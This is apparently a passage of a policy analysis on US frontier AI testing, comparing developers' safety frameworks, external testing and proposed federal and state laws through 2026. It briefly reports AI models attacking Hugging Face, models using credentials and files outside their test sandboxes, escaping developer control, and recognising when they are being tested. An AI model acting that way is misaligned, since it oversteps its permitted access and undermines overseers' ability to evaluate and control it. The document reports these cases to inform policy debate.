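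The case for insurers is weaker. An insurer could reward testing without a government order by charging more to cover untested models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent suggested that developers form a jointly owned insurance company, set minimum standards and police each other. That could work as a common rule, but it is only a proposal and gives developers no reason to test today.

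State law is a more serious rival to federal policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 lets frontier developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information about those practices, and that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. A new president cannot revoke a state law, but in December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. The European Union's AI Act is also mandatory for companies that want European customers, whoever is US president.

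The objection is therefore strongest for routine matters such as writing a safety plan and reporting incidents, where a binding law gives companies a stronger reason to invest than a voluntary federal programme does. It is weaker for classified tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, because state officials lack the secret information those tests require, and for the timing of a release, because the June ban took effect within hours.

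## What developers did as the policy changed

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026. If federal pressure were the main reason developers test their models, they should have tested less after the first event and more after the second. The companies' own documents give some evidence of whether they did.

A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a new model, usually including its safety tests. A safety framework is a developer's set of rules for what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, such as adding safeguards or delaying release. Developers write both documents themselves, so they are better evidence of what a developer was willing to disclose or promise than of what it did.

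### Under Biden's order, October 2023 to January 2025

| Developer | US government testing | Time for testers | Safety report | Own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, before release | Too short for a full assessment | With release | First version, December 2023 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release | Limited | With release | Revised October 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | No agreement | Unclear | With Gemini 1.5's announcement | First version, May 2024 |
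| Meta | Llama 3.1, after release | Unclear | With release | None yet |
| xAI | No agreement | Unclear | None for Grok 2 | None yet |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic let the government test a model before release. The other three developers did not sign a testing agreement, though they were under the same president and had the same reporting duty.

Biden's order had little to do with the frameworks either. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

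In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. All five developers in the table signed. Meta published its first framework and xAI published a draft in February 2025, just after Trump revoked Biden's order, but the summit deadline explains that timing much better than events in Washington do.

### Government testing continued after the revocation

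| Developer and model | US government testing | Longest access for outside testers | Safety report | Own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | CAISI | Two to three weeks | With release | Looser in April 2025 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CAISI had access to Anthropic's systems during development | British testers received a version a week before release | With release | Looser in February 2026 |
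| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Testers not named | Three to five weeks | About three weeks late | Broader in February and September 2025 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No outside testing mentioned | Unclear | With release | First version, February 2025 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Testers not named | More than five weeks | Six weeks late | Draft in February 2025, final version in August |

Most of the information on testers comes from *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules. The institute relied on company documents and a survey of the companies.

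OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with government testers after the change of president. In 2025, CAISI tested GPT-5 for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, along with Britain's institute and seven other outside groups. Anthropic said its cooperation grew from "initial consultations" into access at various stages of a model's development. Both companies valued the testers' expertise and did not need a federal requirement to keep using it.

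The access times are harder to interpret. xAI reported the longest access, five weeks, and said it had given testers a version without safety training or filters. It did not name the testers, so outsiders cannot ask them whether that was enough time or what they found. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated six weeks after the model's release, xAI committed to reducing the risks of both malicious use and loss of control.

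Testers can also learn more in the same amount of time if they have better access. Google's testers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters off, while OpenAI also offered some testers a version trained without refusals. But OpenAI's outside tests ended after many of its employees had started using GPT-5. The tests could still have changed the public release, but they came too late to protect the company from the risks of that early internal use.

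OpenAI also had the final say over what its system card included about the testers' work. Testers could publish separately after OpenAI reviewed their text for confidential material, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI said it used outside testers to check its safety claims and guard against blind spots.

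### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but did not publish a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the Biden White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

According to a timeline compiled by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". On 9 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally, but did not answer direct questions about whether Britain's institute had taken part.

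The six-page card Google published on 16 April did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the information on safety tests "meager", according to Fortune. Google said any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

In its defence, Google said in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes one detailed technical report per family of models, after general availability. This is convenient for a developer that keeps changing an experimental model, but it does little for the people already using the model, who face the same risks whatever the company calls the release.

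The pressure on Google came from journalists, campaigners and outside experts, not from the White House, which was then writing a plan to remove barriers to AI. Google's reporting still improved. In November 2025 it published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and in December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside organizations that had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

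OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the separate Pro version of the model.

### Looser promises at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, during the argument over Gemini. It added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

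The reasoning is that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm. That may be true when the ability is available in an open-weight model that anyone can download. It is less convincing when both models are closed, because a second poorly protected model gives criminals another one to use when the first company bans them. OpenAI would also decide whether its own conditions were met.

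Other developers did this too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compared 12 companies' frameworks, found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively over time. If each company may relax its requirements when another does, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their requirements without breaking their commitments.

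Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In exchange, the company promised more disclosure, including a public plan of safety goals and regular "Risk Reports" on its models. It published a Risk Report in August 2026, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

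Anthropic gave several reasons: the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was still uncertain, one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The last reason is unusually direct evidence that federal policy affected a company's safety rules. The federal government never asked Anthropic to drop the promise, but without a common rule the company expected a pause to put it at a disadvantage while its rivals carried on, which is the problem Gan's model describes.

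Google broadened its *Frontier Safety Framework* in the same period. The third version, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks it covered and included an early approach to misalignment. Google kept its freedom to change course, however, writing in the framework that it expects the rules to "evolve substantially".

### From Mythos Preview to Gemini 4, April to December 2026

| Developer and model | US government testing | Time for testers | Safety report | Own framework |
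|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Review confirmed by Altman | Unclear | With release | Required safeguards for use inside the company |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | American organisations reportedly tested it | Unclear | With release | Continued Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon | Early access confirmed by Google | Unclear | October 2026, the month of general release | New "tracked" capability levels |
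| Meta | No known agreement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | CAISI agreement a month after the model card | Unclear | Card dated 7 April | Unclear |

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, which it disclosed. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral. OpenAI also said this level of government access and oversight should not become permanent.

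Google was more willing to present government access as routine. When it introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it said it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access" (quoted in The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Argon*). It opened the model to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). This 13-day gap is as long as OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6, but it does not show how long officials had the model, because Google may have shared it before the announcement.

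Google repeated the approach with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. It gave the model first to selected security specialists and again took part in the government's voluntary process, according to Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Anthropic had promised early access in June, and in September the White House reportedly asked to test new models before the British institute did. These events make a US government test likely but do not prove that one took place.

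The evidence that the government reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker still. The review Altman confirmed was of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The White House's stated policy of testing every new frontier model would cover GPT-6.2 Astra, unless officials regarded it as a minor upgrade. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the model as better at professional work and priced 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra.

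xAI let unnamed outsiders test an early version of Grok 4.20 to see which requests it refused, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). That was a month before its agreement with CAISI. Meta remains the hardest of the five to assess, because neither the August briefing nor the Accord required it to show officials a model.

### Stricter controls before a model leaves the company

GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a company's own framework affecting how it handled a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, the framework required safeguards even for internal use because the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability.

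OpenAI encrypted copies of the model and restricted access to them. It monitored all use of the model with tools and kept staff on call to stop dangerous work. Employees could not use a version until it had passed tests of its behaviour, and OpenAI paused projects that did not yet meet the new rules. It adopted the first of these controls after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, and added more when it realised how capable Astra might be.

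The system card also shows why testers' time matters. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 tasks involving flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts saw one when they gave Astra more time to attack a browser. It took 29 hours to break out of a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 to succeed against the official one. The targets and tools differed, so time may not fully explain the different results. Still, an outside tester with a few days and a smaller budget could easily have missed the result that put the model in OpenAI's highest category.

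Longer reports do not solve this problem. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages in April 2025. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 and includes sections on independent external testing. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but complained that Google varied which older models it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. He also found many scores impossible to interpret.

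Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside its test environment in 3.1 percent of Anthropic's scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 in June. Despite this large apparent improvement in safety, Anthropic acknowledged that the new models' behaviour in ordinary use is harder to predict because they expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security.

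### Which changes can be tied to federal policy?

Several other things changed at the same time, so timing alone is weak evidence that federal policy caused developers to act differently. The evidence is stronger when a company gave federal policy as its reason, or when no other rule required the same behaviour.

| Change | Link to federal policy | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Strong | Rising hacking ability |
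| Government access to Gemini 4 | Strong | Wish for expert help |
| Continued work with CAISI in 2025 | Partial | Useful findings, good relations |
| End of Anthropic's promise to pause | Partial | Competition, uncertain science |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Weak | Competition |
| Safety reports at release | Weak | California law, public criticism |
| More outside testing | Weak | European code, rising capability |
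| OpenAI's controls on internal use | Weak | Hugging Face attack, its own framework |

**State law.** Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, and to describe how far outside evaluators took part. This is a more obvious reason for punctual reports than Trump's June order, which requires no public report. But SB 53 cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic usually published on time before 2026. It probably mattered more to companies that had been late, such as Google and xAI. New York's similar law explains even less of the conduct before 2026, because the governor signed it only in December 2025, after California's.

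Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice in 2025 accepted a more specific duty than any in the US government's documents. They must get qualified independent evaluators to assess a model for systemic risks, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. They must also give those evaluators enough time, as well as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

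OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, three months before the code was finished. The companies already differed in how much they let outsiders see, and those differences may also explain who signed.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, before Trump had signed any order on early access, so a sufficiently dangerous model can lead a company to stage its release without being asked. Google's slow introduction of Argon resembled Anthropic's approach, as *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* in Hürriyet Daily News noted. The June order therefore explains officials' early access to Argon better than it explains the public's wait. According to thezvi, Google said it had expanded its safety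 reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly.

Even the effects of a direct order may fade. To end the June ban, Anthropic added a filter that also blocked harmless programming requests more often. By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said its protection was just as strong. If so, better engineering reduced the inconvenience that the government's intervention had caused ordinary users.

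The Accord may offer a clearer test of federal influence because it calls for measures that few developers already had. In the 2025 comparison of 12 frameworks, seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. The Accord's signatories have until 31 December 2026 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. If Meta and xAI do so on the same schedule as Anthropic and OpenAI, competition and rising capability alone would not explain the shared timing well.

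## Should testing be voluntary or required by law?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have worked with government testers longer than any other developers, want Congress to require independent checks of frontier models. Trump wants the companies to check themselves. In *'We can't stifle it'*, Kinnard (2026) quoted him on the day of the Accord as saying AI leaders "have to self-police".

A law on testing could require developers to test their own models, to let outsiders test them, or to get permission before each release. People who favour one of these may oppose another. OpenAI, for example, wants compulsory government tests but does not want the testers to be able to stop a release.

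### The case for a legal requirement

The argument for a law begins with a conflict of interest. A developer collects the revenue from an early release, while other people may suffer most of the harm if criminals use the model. Trump thinks the companies' self-interest is enough protection. According to inSüdthüringen's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German news report, he said companies would not let something go wrong because their businesses were at stake, and that they would also control each other.

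That is a good argument about harm to a company's own customers. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day, though no law required it to. The argument is weaker for harm to strangers, because it may be impossible to trace an attack to a particular model. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so a developer worth $100 billion that caused $300 billion in damage could pay for only a third of it. OpenAI had plenty at stake in July 2026, and its models still broke into Hugging Face. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones, in *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), that the risks would remain without interventions that "actually change the incentives" companies face in testing.

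Supporters of a law also point out that a developer can leave a voluntary arrangement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". But no developer is known to have left CAISI's programme, and CAISI did its most useful work during months of close contact that no statute required. A company compelled by law might hand over only the minimum and have lawyers answer the testers' questions.

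Congress could reduce that risk by requiring developers to give basic access and leaving closer cooperation voluntary. The good record of voluntary testing so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. A developer has the most reason to withdraw when it expects a bad result and a rival is about to release a competing model. Outsiders do not know whether any developer has yet been in that position.

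Mandatory testing is useful only if the testers are competent. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the federal government has advantages no company can match, including classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. But CAISI has struggled with short test periods and frequent leadership changes, and it lacks formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted.

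OpenAI proposes building up CAISI first and beginning compulsory tests later, with a time limit set by law. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from waiting indefinitely, but it would also let a future government disable the requirement by understaffing CAISI, without repealing it. Congress could allow a short extension when testers had found signs of serious danger but had not finished testing.

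After the June 2026 export controls, supporters could also argue that the government will intervene anyway and should do so under clear rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that "ad hoc executive actions" could make America lose its lead and still let dangerous technology through, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

A testing law would not by itself prevent another such episode. Officials could still use export controls against a company that had passed every required test, unless Congress limited those powers too. But if Congress did limit them, officials might have no quick way to respond to a danger that the testing law did not cover.

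### The case for keeping testing voluntary

*Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Trump told Time magazine that regulation could put American technology companies out of business. He had already delayed the June order because he feared losing ground to China. David Sacks welcomed the order's shorter review.

But a compulsory review that overlapped with a developer's own tests might delay a release by only five days. Even if Chinese companies have halved the eight-month gap that CAISI estimated in May 2026, five days is about 4 percent of the remaining four months. Anthropic lost 18 days to the improvised ban in June. The worry about China is more serious if the law requires official permission with no time limit, because a cautious official could then delay a model for months.

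Compulsory testing would also make heavy demands on a small number of experts. CAISI can now concentrate on the models that worry it most, but a law would require it to test every model that met the definition. If five developers each released four such models a year, CAISI would have to do 20 evaluations annually. That is close to its recent pace, but until now it could choose how deeply to test, and some of the models were Chinese ones that it could test without a launch deadline. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of the House published in June, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop. That is more than six times its 2026 funding, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

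Some critics suspect that large developers want regulation to protect them from competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that companies seeking both new rules and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* adds that compulsory reviews would favour well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

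A law can exempt small companies. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt. So would a company that spent $900 million on research, earned almost nothing and trained a model that could break into banks' computer systems. Congress therefore has to choose between burdening some small companies and missing some dangerous models.

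Ferguson's objection also applies to the voluntary system, since smaller developers cannot read the White House's unpublished framework. His suspicion about motives doesn't settle whether a rule is good, because a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

A power to block models could also become a way to punish companies that a president dislikes. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, after the Pentagon's designation and the June ban. Its framework suggests several limits:

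- The agency would have to ask a court to act.
- It could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk.
- It would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standard.
- A developer could challenge a decision through a fast court review.

OpenAI's proposal avoids the problem by giving CAISI no power to block anything. But a president who wanted to stop a dangerous model would then have to find another law to use, as the administration did in June. The company would again face a decision governed by few rules.

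### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published its plan on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before public release, and recommend improvements. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

Under OpenAI's plan, a company could release a model the day after CAISI found that it could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The company would know that customers, journalists and any future court could read CAISI's warning. Publishing such warnings would be a large change for CAISI, which now publishes little about American models.

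Anthropic's June framework relied more on private evaluators and less on CAISI. "Self-assessment is not enough," the company wrote. It proposed that developers regularly hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. It also set out options under which an agency could seek fines, stop a developer from releasing further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The agency might act if a report was missing, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe.

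Politico published a draft bill by Anthropic on 16 October. The company said the bill represented the June framework, but the bill's power to block models was narrower than some of the framework's options. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

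A model that seemed likely to help someone kill 40 people would therefore stay on the market unless it also threatened very large damage. A model that enabled $10 billion of fraud would stay on the market too, because fraud is not one of the listed dangers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* compared the clause to California's SB 53, which uses similar numbers. SB 53 uses them to define the risks developers must plan for and report on, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government can stop a model.

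Safety advocates reacted angrily, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected their main objections. Evaluators would not need a licence, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft bill directs judges to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but not how leaving it available might harm the public. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later.

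The objection about evaluators is the hardest for Anthropic to answer because the company had raised the same problem in June, when it warned against "evaluator shopping" and suggested rating evaluators and assigning them at random. Calvin's point may matter less in practice, because a judge who had found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would be unlikely to ignore it. Bullock also called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, although he thought it weaker than the main House bill. Hashim preferred its rules on company security.

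Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and that the company promised to rewrite it.

### The FRONTIER Act and its prospects

That House bill is the FRONTIER Act, short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and other cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023.

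According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), these developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The government would license the reviewers and could revoke the licences of those whose work proved unreliable. It could also halt dangerous deployments. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

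Private reviewers would ease the shortage of government testers, but the government would still need its own classified tests of weapons knowledge.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Who could stop a release | Effect on state frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June paper | CAISI before release, with periodic outside assessments | Only the developer | Overrides them |
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | Several options, including an agency or a court | Leaves them alone unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
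| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides them |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Licensed private organisations | The government | Overrides them |

Of the four, OpenAI's paper most clearly calls for a government test before release. Anthropic's draft has evaluators examine a company and its models periodically, so the company could release a new model between reviews.

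The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December. Then Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. She might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

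A bill for mandatory reviews failed to pass the Senate on 29 September, the day of the Accord. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill, on catastrophic risks, according to The News International. Its support from both parties may matter more next year than the Democratic majorities.

Trump could veto a testing law. In September he dismissed calls for regulation and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. With at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them if everyone voted. They would need four Republican senators just to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that usually takes 60 votes to overcome.

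### State laws and the effort to override them

The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois all require disclosure, and Illinois also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. These laws therefore probably do more to stop developers from abandoning current practices than to make them adopt new ones.

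The White House wants a single, lighter national standard. Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted.

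Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has so far refused to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

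The White House can still influence states without that power. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but never passed the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

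Technology companies argue that different rules in every state are expensive, especially for small businesses. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate covers AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what testing a few frontier models would cost.

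A better reason for one national testing rule is that a model is the same in Texas as in California, so having several states test it separately would waste the time of scarce experts. But if Congress overrides state laws without creating a strong federal rule, developers may face fewer duties than they do now. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

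Trahan's rewrite tries to solve this with "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Courts might struggle to decide which law is more protective if, for example, a state required faster incident reports and the federal law required more detailed ones. A floor would also give the industry less of the uniformity it wants, so the bill could lose Republican votes.

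### Using existing law after something goes wrong

Trump would rather punish wrongdoing than regulate in advance. "I have a guardrail," he told Time, naming the Justice Department and the FBI. His June order also calls for more prosecutions of people who use AI in cyberattacks, according to The Decoder. But prosecutors usually act after a crime, and often against the attacker, so a developer that skipped testing may face little risk of prosecution.

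The FTC can investigate AI developers. On 30 September, the day after companies signed the Accord, news broke that the agency would examine OpenAI, Anthropic and others for risks to consumers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called this the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. The inquiry may reveal how companies test their products, but consumer protection is an awkward basis for dealing with a model that helps someone attack people who have never used it.

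California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case could have some of the same effects as a law requiring testing. If a court decides that a careful developer would have contained its agents better, other developers will have a financial reason to check their own containment before running similar tests. But a judgment could take years, and it would depend on the facts of one incident.

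Congress could also limit what state courts can do about such dangers. Anthropic's leaked draft would stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, according to Hashim. In June, the company had argued that federal law should not interfere with claims under state law.
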